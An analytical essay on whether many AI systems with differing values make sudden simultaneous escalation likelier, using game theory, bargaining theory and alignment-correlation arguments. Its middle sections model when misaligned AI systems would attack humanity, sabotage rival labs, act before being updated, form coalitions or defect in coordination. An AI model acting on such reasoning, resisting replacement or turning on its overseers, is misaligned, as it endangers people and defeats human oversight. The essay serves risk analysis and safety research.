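# Whether many AI systems with differing values make sudden, simultaneous escalation more likely

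## What the question asks and how separate acts become simultaneous

Governments, firms and armed forces have begun to let AI systems advise them and sometimes act for them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues noted in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that such systems already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to commanders in battle. These systems come from rival developers and may differ in their values and judgement. Researchers disagree about whether such differences raise or lower the chance of a sudden crisis in which many systems turn aggressive at once.

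Suppose ten states each use an AI system to read their radar and satellite data, and each system was built by a different developer. One night all ten systems detect the same object climbing over the sea, which could be a missile or a research rocket. Each system has a few minutes to advise its government. Several recommend waiting, a couple recommend putting forces on alert, and one recommends striking before the object lands. Would the states have been safer with ten copies of a single system? The copies would have agreed with one another, which is reassuring if they read the signal correctly but alarming if they all misread it. Ten trading firms watching an unexplained fall in a share price are in a similar position, with less at stake.

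We should expect even competent systems to disagree in this way. The economist Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or make the opposite mistake and provoke an inadvertent attack. For a given budget, stricter criteria against one error mean looser criteria against the other. Ten developers who each have to choose a balance will probably not all choose the same one.

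### Plural systems, differing opinions and escalation

Plural AI systems are several AI systems of comparable power that different parties build or run, and that can each act without the others' consent. The freedom to act alone matters most here, because ten systems that must all approve a strike pose quite different risks from ten that can each launch one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw a related distinction between a "unipolar" future, which one artificial superintelligence shapes, and a "multipolar" one, which several shape. Plural systems as defined here need not be superintelligent or even especially ambitious.

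The systems may differ in their goals (what they value) or in their judgements (what they take to be true or wise). If one system gives weight only to its own state's territory and another to a whole alliance, their goals differ. If both want above all to avoid a war, but one puts the chance of a missile at 70% and the other at 5%, only their judgements differ. Better evidence can narrow differences in judgement, but it does little to narrow differences in goals and may even sharpen them by showing each side exactly what it stands to lose.

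Hammond and colleagues classify failures by much the same distinction. They use "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal but fail to cooperate, and "conflict" for agents whose goals diverge. In a small driving experiment on miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on the American convention of pulling right for an ambulance, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling left. Both copies were meant to clear the road, but the pair failed to do so in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

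Escalation is a step that raises the intensity or stakes of a conflict or disturbance, such as putting bombers in the air or dumping shares into a falling market. It need not be hostile, since a step intended as purely defensive can still raise the stakes for everyone else. Sudden escalation by many systems at once requires several such steps within an interval too short for people to intervene between them.

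### Common cause, cascade and pre-emption

Ten separate decisions can fall together in three ways.

Systems act through a **common cause** when they share a flaw, a data source or a trigger, and do not react to one another. In the example, all ten developers might have trained their systems on archives in which that radar signature always meant a missile. All ten systems would then raise the alarm in the same minute, and each would have done so without the other nine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agent insurance whose lead author works for an AI underwriting company, puts the share of deployments that rely on just three model providers at over 80%. A defect at one provider could quickly reach every application that runs on its models. A mild case occurred in 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, many users found it sycophantic,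 and the company reversed the change a week later.

Using agents from different firms only partly protects against them acting alike. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that when firms use overlapping training data and similar foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs), their agents may converge on similar strategies without any collaboration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that agents built on the same base model may fail together, but describes the evidence from deployed systems as limited.

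In a **cascade**, each system's act triggers the next. One state's system misreads the rocket and sends up bombers. A second system had correctly ignored the rocket, but it sees the bombers and puts missiles on alert, and a third responds to the missiles. Only the first system misread the original signal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version among agents that work on a common task, where one agent makes an error and the next accepts it as valid input. Similarity makes this kind of cascade worse because agents with the same blind spots are poor at catching one another's mistakes.

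Whether a cascade dies out depends on how many further acts each act provokes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve staff members in a personal capacity, models this for a compromise, such as a software exploit, that spreads through a large population of agents. Let β be the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. The outbreak stays small if β is below 1, but above that it can reach a share S of the population, where S = 1 − e^(−βS). This share is about 80% when β is 2. Variety lowers β here, because an exploit that works on one model may fail on another. Variety does less to limit reactions to a threatening move such as sending bombers, because any system that detects them, whoever built it, will treat them as a threat.

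**Pre-emption** occurs when a system acts first because it expects others to act. A system may be quite sure, and correct, that a detected object is a research rocket, yet still recommend a strike because it expects the neighbour's cruder system to mistake the rocket for a missile and attack. In Schelling's example, a householder meets a burglar downstairs, and each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

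Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of a surprise attack can reinforce itself when both sides calculate rationally. In his model, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both attack at once, h if it attacks alone, and −h if only the other side attacks. The value of h rises with the first-strike advantage, the gain from attacking before the other side does, but stays below 1, so both sides prefer peace. If there is also a chance P that the other side will attack anyway, through madness, accident or a hidden preference for war, the expected payoff is (1 − P) − Ph from waiting and (1 − P)h from attacking. Attacking therefore becomes the better choice once P exceeds 1 − h.

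When h = 0.5 and each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, neither chooses to attack, and fear doesn't raise the risk above that 20%. If one side's chance is 80%, both are certain to attack, because the calmer side has to strike first and the other side knows it. Fear either adds nothing or makes attack certain, so suspicion doesn't build gradually. Schelling gets a gradual spiral only by assuming that people act on nerves rather than calculation, so that each man is more likely to shoot the more frightened he is, and grows more frightened as the other does. Language models usually draw their answers at random from a distribution that shifts with what they read, so this second model may describe them better than the first.

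People who write about plural AI systems fall into four groups that disagree about which of these routes matters. Those who expect differing systems to strike early or fight are mainly concerned with pre-emption, while those who fear similarity are concerned with common cause. A third, more hopeful group expects rival systems to check one another before any route led to simultaneous escalation. The fourth group thinks a fast enough cascade makes the systems' opinions nearly irrelevant.

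### The arithmetic of independent and identical errors

Part of the dispute is a matter of counting. Suppose each of n systems has a chance p of acting wrongly when a harmless signal arrives, and the errors are independent, so one system's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that none acts wrongly is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that all of them do is pⁿ. If the systems instead always make the same errors, both the chance that at least one acts wrongly and the chance that all do equal p.

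The table below shows the results for ten systems with an error rate of 1%. In the middle row, the systems either all err together or not at all on half of all occasions, and err independently on the other half.

| Errors | At least one acts wrongly | All ten act wrongly | Average number of wrong acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 1 in 100 billion billion | 0.1 |
| Half shared | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
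| Identical | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

The average number of wrong acts is the same in every row, but variety changes how the acts cluster. Independent systems commit them one at a time over many occasions, while all ten identical systems commit them together on one occasion in a hundred. In the middle row, a moderate amount of shared error brings back half of the joint risk but removes less than half of the risk of a lone act.

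Which row is worst depends on how much harm a single wrong act can do. If one missile is enough to start a war, the first column of percentages matters most, and ten independent systems are nearly ten times as dangerous as ten copies. If harm occurs only when ten banks sell together, the copies are much more dangerous.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied how one agent can act alone even when all the agents want the common good and differ only in judgement. Each agent can take an irreversible step on its own, and does so if it estimates that the step's value is positive. When the true value is −1 and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent takes the step by mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about one half, but all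 four do so only about once in 1,600 tries. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead.

Such agents can protect themselves by requiring a higher estimate before they act. In one version of the model, where the step's true value is itself uncertain, four agents do best if each acts only when its estimate exceeds 1, rather than zero. This remedy depends on the agents sharing a goal. A system that values only its own state's interests has no reason to hold back for the sake of the group, so differing goals are harder to manage here than differing judgements, even when the raw error rates are the same.

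The systems are also probably not fully independent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Ten frontier developers may therefore belong closer to the middle row than the top one.

As long as the systems' errors are independent, having many systems makes it more likely that at least one will act wrongly, but much less likely that they will all do so together. This stops being true once the systems react to one another.

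Systems can quickly stop acting independently when they have reason to pre-empt one another. A system with one rival that errs 1% of the time faces a 1% chance of an unprovoked attack. With nine independent rivals, the chance that at least one attacks is 8.6%. Under Schelling's condition, striking first against one rival is worthwhile only if a successful surprise attack is worth more than 99% of the value of peace. Against nine, the threshold falls to 91%, if they are treated as a single opponent (a simplification, since his model has only two players). The independence that makes a joint error so improbable therefore also gives every system a stronger reason to strike first, and once one finds that reason sufficient, the others can work that out too.

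Nagaraj and Lee reach a compatible result for agents that follow the crowd. If each agent passes on a fraction λ of the average behaviour of its peers, any disturbance they all share grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), which doubles it when λ is one half. If there is no shared disturbance and λ is constant, imitation raises the general level of activity but creates no common swings in a large population, because individual fluctuations still cancel out. Common swings can appear, however, if agents defer to one another more under stress. For example, if each agent's own disturbances average 1, and λ is 0.2 on calm days and 0.8 on bad ones, the population's average is 1.25 on calm days and 5 on bad ones. This happens even though the agents share no model or flaw, only the conditions that make them defer to one another more. Nagaraj and Lee treat their parameters as illustrative, and nobody has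 yet measured λ for AI systems in a real crisis.

The debate draws on two comparisons for evidence of how reacting systems behave. One is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes amid heavy trading by high-speed algorithms. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that the algorithms contributed to the fall but did not cause it.

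The other comparison is nuclear deterrence, in which near-certain retaliation gives each of several hostile states a reason not to strike first. Deterrence has survived false alarms partly because of people such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a computer's warning of incoming missiles as false (World Economic Forum, *Resilience, Peace and Security*, 2018).

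## The view that differing AI systems would strike early or fight each other

People who expect differing AI systems to strike early usually base their argument on the systems' goals. For example, one system's goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and another's to make as many pencils as possible. These examples are deliberately silly, but the argument applies to any goal that more resources always advance. Metal used for paperclips can't be used for pencils, so each system does worse the more its rival controls. Both also have reason to overpower the people who might switch them off. A lone system with such a goal could hide it for decades while gathering strength, but a system with rivals has limited time because one of them may win first.

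An AI system's rival can also be a newer version from the same developer. Companies keep updating their software, and an update sometimes changes a system's goals. If the old version's goal is to make red paperclips and the new version's will be to make blue ones, the old version loses everything it values unless it acts before the update.

### A race between power and competition

A simple model shows how the deadline works. It assumes that advanced systems are single-minded maximisers, which pursue one goal without limit and regardless of the consequences, and that only one goal can prevail in the end. Seeing where these assumptions lead can be useful even to readers who don't accept them.

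Let P be the chance that a system would defeat humanity if it attacked now, and let N be the number of systems competing for final victory, including itself. If all of them are equally likely to win the war that follows, the system's overall chance of success is P/N. In practice their chances will differ, because older systems have a head start while newer ones have fewer bugs and more training data. N is therefore an effective number of competitors, which grows slowly if early systems keep their advantage and quickly if newer ones overtake them. Waiting raises both P and N.

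The table starts with a P of 1% and an N of 1. The growth rates are only illustrative.

| Years waited | Chance of success if P doubles yearly and N grows 1.5-fold | Chance of success if P grows 1.5-fold yearly and N doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.06% |

When power grows faster than competition, the system should wait. Its overall chance peaks at about 6.8% after six years and eight months, when P, its chance against humanity, reaches 100%. Each new rival after that only lowers its overall chance, so it should strike then. It may strike even sooner, because a plan that was ready after four years would give it an overall chance of nearly 10%, even if its chance against humanity could never exceed 50%.

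If an AI system's competitors are improving faster than it is, its best time to attack is immediately. This is true even if its chance of success is one in 100,000, because that chance will only shrink. The systems that improve most slowly therefore have the strongest reason to attack, and we would expect a series of failed attacks, which people might take as warnings.

A system in this position has one other option: slowing its rivals down. It might sabotage AI companies, or provoke a competing system into a moderately destructive attack so that frightened governments restrict new systems. If it does this after three years, loses half its own power in the process, and N then grows only 1.2-fold a year, its chance of success drops to 0.2% but climbs to about 2% over the following decade, twice what an immediate attack offered. If the sabotage takes six years to work, the chance never gets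 back to 1%. So even a system that has decided against an all-out attack may have reason to commit smaller hostile acts, and to commit them early.

Whether the attacks would be simultaneous depends on whether competition or each system's power grows faster. If competition grows faster, each system strikes soon after its release, so the attacks come one at a time. If power grows faster, systems of similar age and ability reach their best moment to strike at about the same time. A system that can predict when its rivals will strike then has a reason to strike just before them, and its rivals can predict this too.

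### Coalitions and informers

Rival systems could also cooperate for a while. If several pooled their knowledge, their joint power might grow faster than the competition, in which case they would wait, strike together and fight over the gains afterwards. They could destroy any system that refused to join. This is probably the worst case for humanity, because the systems could correct one another's mistakes and nobody would notice the plot until it was too late to stop it.

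Such a coalition would be hard to hold together, because every member plans to destroy the others eventually. A member that grows slowly falls further behind each day, so it has reason to turn on the faster ones soon. A system whose goal requires living people, such as keeping them permanently drugged and happy, has to stop a paperclip maker from killing them. Any member can also inform on the others to win people's trust and remove a competitor. Schelling described the same problem in a criminal gang under police pressure, where some members consider killing those who might talk, and those in danger consider talking to protect themselves. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests making use of this weakness, arguing that AI systems with a wide range of architectures might find it difficult to coordinate against people because they think in very different ways.

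Another possibility is that whichever system defeats humanity gains a decisive lead over all the others. Each system would then have to stop whichever one was ahead, even if that meant helping humans. They would pull down one leader after another, and people could survive by playing them off against each other. The systems would still resist anything that threatened all of them, such as shutting down the electricity grid. In this scenario many systems turn aggressive at once, but their target is another AI system.

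### When a small fear is enough

A payoff table can show the trouble inside a coalition. Suppose two systems, A and B, are growing in secret, and each can either attack the other now or wait. Each entry gives A's percentage chance of final victory, followed by B's.

| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. Attacking is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had waited.

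The result depends on the systems having different goals. If A and B wanted exactly the same outcome, a victory for either would satisfy both, and each would care only about the sum of the two numbers. That sum is 100 if both wait, 61 if one attacks and 40 if both do, so neither would attack. However, copies of the same model can still have different goals. Two copies loyal to rival states face the same dilemma as two systems from different developers.

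The dilemma above depends on an advantage of one percentage point. If the 51 is lowered to 49 (a variation added here), waiting becomes the best reply to waiting, so two systems that trust each other have no reason to attack. But attacking is still the best reply to an attack. If A thinks that B will attack with probability q, waiting is worth 50(1 − q) + 10q to A, and attacking is worth 49(1 − q) + 20q. Attacking is better once q exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

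This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack again. His general rule compares two mistakes. A loses one point here by attacking a rival that would have waited, and ten by waiting for a rival that attacks, so it should attack once the odds of being attacked exceed 1 to 10. If surprise were worth only 40, the two mistakes would be equally bad, and A could wait as long as it put the chance of being attacked at no more than 50%.

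Adding rivals raises the total risk toward the threshold. The 8.6% risk from nine independent rivals, worked out earlier, is just below 1 in 11, and a tenth rival would push it above. Risk also builds up over time. In a version of the game where the players take turns, Schelling found that the decision to attack depends on the total risk over all remaining turns. A 1% chance of an irrational attack on each turn comes to 18% over twenty turns, so a player who looks that far ahead may attack on the first.

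His unusual remedy is for a player to weaken itself or strengthen its opponent. Two business partners who distrust each other can each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business together. Similarly, a state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise an enemy, or by paying for the enemy's warning system.

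In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) doubts that fear alone would often cause a war. He argues that a small number of states should be able to settle the matter by talking if each prefers peace as long as the others keep it. He also cites an argument by Robert Powell that rational adversaries would not fall into Schelling's dynamic. The objection is fair when two parties have time to talk and some way to check what they hear, but it is weaker for ten systems that have minutes to decide and can each act alone.

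### How the most favourable estimate decides

Systems that share a goal may still strike early if their judgements differ. When each can act alone, the system with the most favourable estimate of a strike decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize. As the group grows, the highest estimate rises further above the true value, even though the average estimate of a large group is usually close to it.

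If ten systems are considering a pre-emptive strike, with a true value of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 as in the earlier example, the highest of their estimates will typically be about +0.5. There is an 82% chance that at least one will favour the strike.

The curse can also undermine peace agreements. When an arrangement works only if everyone joins, the most pessimistic agent can block it for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues give United Nations Security Council vetoes as an example, though they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than differing views of the common good.

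One proposed remedy is for the agents to share their data and reasoning before any of them acts. This takes time, and the agents often still disagree afterward. Another is for each agent to require a higher estimate of the step's value before it acts. It can set that threshold by asking what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group.

Finally, agents can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing law or hold a majority vote. If the agents can't talk, each can imagine how a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, removes the bias towards action. With five systems and the same errors as before, the chance of a mistaken strike is 58% if each may act alone, but 3% if three of the five must agree.

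Bostrom and colleagues note, as an objection to their own proposal, that much progress has come from people who acted against the majority, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A rule of deference would also restrain a lone system that was right. The more serious difficulty with multiple AI systems is that they can, by definition, act without one another's consent, so voting makes a system no safer if it accepts the result only when it wins.

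Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* applies similar arithmetic to differing goals. It considers how many people, with how many different values, should hold power after a very rapid advance in AI. Each additional holder of power raises the chance that at least one is a "destroyer", who wants something that ruins the future for everyone else. If one candidate in 10,000 is a destroyer, ten holders have a 0.1% chance of including one, and 10,000 have a 63% chance. Sharing information would not help, because a destroyer isn't mistaken about anything. But the danger exists only if one actor can do enormous damage alone. Forethought considers this somewhat unlikely, since the others would probably see the threat coming and demand safeguards.

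### Why rivals should prefer a deal

The main reply to the view that rivals must fight is the bargaining theory of war. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two states must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), and any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

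A weaker side gets a worse deal, but both sides can still do better by bargaining than by fighting. If one state has a 70% chance of winning, war is worth $50 to it and $10 to its opponent, which leaves $40 to bargain over. Goldstein applies the same reasoning to a conflict between AI systems and humanity. If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of all resources, fighting is worth 0.4 of the total to each side, while an even split is worth 0.5.

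Even if AI systems are single-minded maximisers, it does not follow that only one goal can win. A system that values every extra paperclip equally should be indifferent between a certain half of all resources and an even chance of getting everything. Since fighting would use up resources, it should prefer the certain half. The paperclip and pencil makers could divide the available metal, or jointly build a successor that makes both products in an agreed ratio.

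Fearon's result assumes that the sides do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that whatever they are fighting over can be divided. He thinks the second condition is easier to meet than it looks, since the parties can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars. An AI system that needed a huge quantity of resources before its goal had any value would be a harder case, because it might prefer a small chance of getting everything to a guaranteed share that was too small to use.

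### How secrets and sudden growth remove the deal

Fearon argues that wars can happen even if deals are nearly always available, because the parties may be unable to find a deal or trust each other to keep it.

They may fail to find it if they disagree about who would win. Suppose that both states in the example are certain of victory. Each now values war at $80 and will accept nothing less, but there is only $100 to divide. The same problem arises if each side puts its own chance at 75%, because each then demands at least $55.

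Exchanging information may not solve this problem. Each side gains from exaggerating its strength, so neither believes the other's claims, and giving honest proof can weaken the side that gives it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. An AI system that had found a way into a rival's computers would be in the same position, because the rival could fix the vulnerability as soon as it saw the proof.

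Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially common when AI systems are involved. Benchmark scores cannot be converted into odds of winning a war, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and AI systems and humans may analyse the same evidence differently. He is writing about war between AI systems and humanity, but much of this should also apply between AI systems from different developers. Fearon treats it as irrational for two parties with identical information to reach different conclusions. Systems with different training might well do so anyway, and that difference in judgement is enough to leave no deal that both prefer to war.

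Even parties that agree about everything can fail to keep a bargain if one of them is about to become much stronger. For example, two systems could divide $100 a year for ten years, or fight a war in the first year that would cost each $20 and give the winner the whole $1,000. At even odds, fighting is worth $480 to each and an even split every year is worth $500, so both prefer peace. But if one system will improve after the first year and would then have a 90% chance of winning, the weaker system could expect only $70 from a war over the remaining $900, and its rival can push its share down to about that. Even if the weaker system received all of the first year's $100, it would end up with $170 rather than $480, so it does better to attack immediately. With these numbers, war becomes the better choice if the rival's chance of winning will rise from 50% to just 56%.

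This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. The growing system would promise an even split for all ten years, since it too gets $500 that way and only $480 from a war. But nothing would hold it to that promise once it is stronger. Fearon points out that the declining side may fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

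AI systems may be particularly prone to such shifts. Goldstein notes that their abilities grow as developers add data and computing power, sometimes jump unexpectedly, and could grow faster if the systems improve themselves. Sudden jumps are worse than steady growth because the parties can keep adjusting their bargain when change is gradual. Some disputes would also be about power itself. If two systems disagree over whether one of them may improve itself, any concession to that system strengthens it in the next negotiation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them reaches superintelligence.

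A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem without any growth. If the two sides are again dividing a single $100, and whichever attacks first has a 75% chance of winning, each can expect $55 from striking first, after the costs of war. Each therefore needs at least $55 to hold back, which adds up to $110, more than there is to divide. If striking first gives only a 65% chance, each needs $45, and a deal is possible. No stable peace exists when the gap between a side's chances of winning if it strikes first and if it strikes second (here 75% and 25%) is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, as a share of the prize. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces this kind of pre-emptive attack and the preventive wars of declining powers to a common mechanism.

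The pure first-strike argument has only limited historical support. Fearon observes that even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme beliefs about the advantage of attacking first, they did not reason that one side would always want to strike whatever diplomats agreed to. They had, after all, lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of possible deals, which makes secrets and disputes more dangerous. Preventive motives seem to him more common and more important.

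Differences between systems could also make a fight harder to contain once it has begun. Goldstein, following Schelling, argues that enemies keep wars limited by recognising the same obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. He worries that AI systems and humans would share few such limits, because an AI system may have no cities or civilians to protect. Two AI systems that both depend on data centres might find it easier to agree on what to spare, but only if both recognise the same limits and each expects the other to respect them.

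### What the view needs

The view depends heavily on whether rival systems can bind themselves to agreements. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two AI systems hostile to human interests estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world. They expect to lose their technical edge if they wait, so they push countries towards war, much like the systems in the right-hand column of the first table. When the United States responds with restraint, they prevent the war by making a deal with the American system, which is stronger but more averse to risk. The American system and its human allies get a quarter of outer space, and the other two systems share the rest.

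All three then design a new AI system to enforce the deal, but producing the chips it runs on takes nearly a year. Until then, countries have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors have to watch the rest. The scenario's author also considers it plausible that the deal collapses and a world war follows. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely either ending is, but it illustrates how much monitoring and enforcement a credible promise might require. AI systems may eventually find it easier than states to prove their intentions, for example by showing one another their code.

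If they can't, early strikes become more likely the more a single strike can achieve. Parties that meet repeatedly can often keep the peace by threatening to retaliate for each betrayal, but Fearon notes that this fails when the betrayed party may not survive to retaliate. A trading system that loses money to a rival can retaliate later, but a system that expects to be deleted can't count on having that chance.

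The number of serious contenders also matters, and it may be much smaller than the number of AI systems. Forethought describes "easygoers", which are easily satisfied and care little about what happens to distant resources. They would have no reason to fight over the last remaining resources, and would hardly count as contenders. There would also be few contenders if building a powerful system required vast facilities. And if the first such system could overpower everyone within months, most of its rivals would be built too late to influence when it acted.

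Differing goals would lead to early strikes only if several systems wanted more than they could all have, each could do great harm alone, and they expected to lose more by waiting than by fighting and could not trust each other's promises. Differing judgements could lead to a strike under fewer conditions, because one mistaken system with the power to take an irreversible step is enough, even if all the others want peace. Many systems would strike at once only if their best moments to attack coincided, or if the first attack convinced the rest that waiting was no longer safe.

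## The view that similarity, not difference, produces simultaneous action

Some researchers argue that similar AI systems are the most likely to reach their best moment to attack at the same time. They accept that rivalry between differing systems would lead to early attacks, but they expect most of those attacks to be weak enough that people could survive and learn from them. Similar systems worry them more because those systems would have little reason to hurry.

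The argument is mainly about alignment. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intended, and misaligned if it pursues others. If ten developers train their systems in nearly the same way, the systems will probably be either all aligned or all misaligned.

Suppose each of ten systems has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If the systems vary enough that these chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one is misaligned, but only a 0.6% chance that more than half are. If the systems are all alike, there is an 80% chance that none is misaligned and a 20% chance that all are.

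### Why AI systems may share their faults

Training a leading AI system costs far more than running it. A developer that has paid for the training can run a great many copies, and most organisations will find it cheaper to license a system than to train their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest systems, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

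Even a government that refuses to depend on a foreign AI system has reason to copy its training method, because a failed training run is expensive. AI systems also help build their successors, and a misaligned system could pass on its goals. Smaller and more reckless developers may try different methods, but their systems will probably be much less capable than the best ones.

Fighter aircraft in the Second World War followed this pattern. The Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Zero came from both sides of the war. Their differences mattered a great deal to pilots, but all three were metal-skinned monoplanes with powerful propeller engines. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample. It developed two quite different atomic bombs at once because nobody was sure which would work. AI developers who are unsure of their methods might hedge in the same way.

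Buyers can also converge on one system even when they would all be better off using different ones. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems. In a simplified version of their model, two firms are looking for the one outstanding applicant in a large pool. Each firm's own recruiters spot this person half the time, independently of the other firm's recruiters. An algorithm that both firms can buy spots the person 70% of the time. If both firms pick the right person, each has an even chance of hiring them.

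When both firms use their own recruiters, each has a 37.5% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant. A firm that switches to the algorithm raises its chance to 52.5% and cuts its rival's to 32.5%. The rival then does better to switch too, which leaves both firms with a 35% chance. This is worse than before, even though each firm now uses a more accurate method. When the algorithm overlooks the applicant, both firms do, whereas one firm's recruiters often noticed the applicant when the other's had not.

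Kleinberg and Raghavan's result requires no outside shock and no mistake by either buyer. It concerns decision quality, not aggression, but ten governments choosing an early-warning system could face the same incentives. Each would want the most accurate one available, whatever the other nine had bought.

Developers also share alignment methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, to assess how well several techniques together protect against disaster. As with the ten warning systems, the risk that all the techniques fail together is tiny if their failures are independent, but no smaller than the risk of a single technique failing if their failures always coincide.

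Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. A variant replaces the people with an AI system that follows written principles. In the third technique, called weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. By Dung and Mai's analysis, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

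- The model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Later training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many other areas.
- Checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Other techniques have different weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which may expose a deceptive system but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering adjusts the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, but a model that learned to deceive early might fool it. Dung and Mai think that combining the two would cover almost every condition on their list, with the last as the main exception. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique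 if it fails on different occasions. For example, if one technique fails 10% of the time, adding another that independently fails 20% of the time reduces the risk of both failing to 2%. Adding one that fails only 10% of the time, but always alongside the first, leaves the risk at 10%.

Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning, without experiments, and call the analysis exploratory. Extending it from one system to many is a further step, though a fairly natural one. If ten companies rely on the three cheap techniques, just one of the five conditions could leave all ten with misaligned systems. The techniques with the fewest of these weaknesses tend to make models less capable or more expensive, so companies that fear falling behind have a reason to avoid them.

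### Why similar systems could afford to wait

A misaligned system that is too weak to win would usually do better to behave well and wait. The risk of being defeated by a rival or replaced by an update would otherwise give it a reason to act sooner, but that reason weakens when the systems share a goal. For example, a system that wants to make red paperclips loses nothing by being replaced if every update also prefers red, and victory by a rival with the same preference would suit it nearly as well as its own.

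Similar AI systems could wait until they were strong enough together and then turn on their human operators at the same moment. This coordinated defection would not require them to exchange messages. Copies of one model that receive similar information may each conclude that it is time to act, as ten copies of a warning system may all misread the same radar signal. People would then face every system at once, with no trustworthy ones left to help them recover.

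People facing similar systems would also have had no warning shot, meaning a failure that does obvious real-world harm but is small enough to survive. Systems with different goals would probably produce several, because some would act on a poor chance of success rather than wait. Differences in goals would therefore cause more incidents but fewer joint ones. This would be an improvement only if people can survive an attack by one system and learn from it.

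### Objections to the argument

Critics have asked what kind of similarity the argument requires. Two systems may share a design and basic training but differ in their fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular job. If alignment depends on fine-tuning, a bank's system may be aligned while an army's is not. Defenders reply that fine-tuning a sufficiently capable model mostly changes which task it performs and leaves its underlying goals unchanged.

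Later experiments count against that reply. Dung and Mai cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in a wide range of unrelated areas. One customer's careless fine-tuning could therefore misalign one copy without changing the others. But the models' standard alignment training did not prevent the change, so they may all share the weakness.

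Misaligned systems would not necessarily have the same goals, either. Some critics expect failures of training to produce more or less random goals, which would make the systems rivals and bring back the race described in the previous section. Defenders expect the same training process to favour the same simple substitutes for what people wanted, so that separate training runs go wrong in similar ways. This is probably the most important disagreement in the debate, because shared misalignment removes the pressure to move early only if the systems' goals are compatible.

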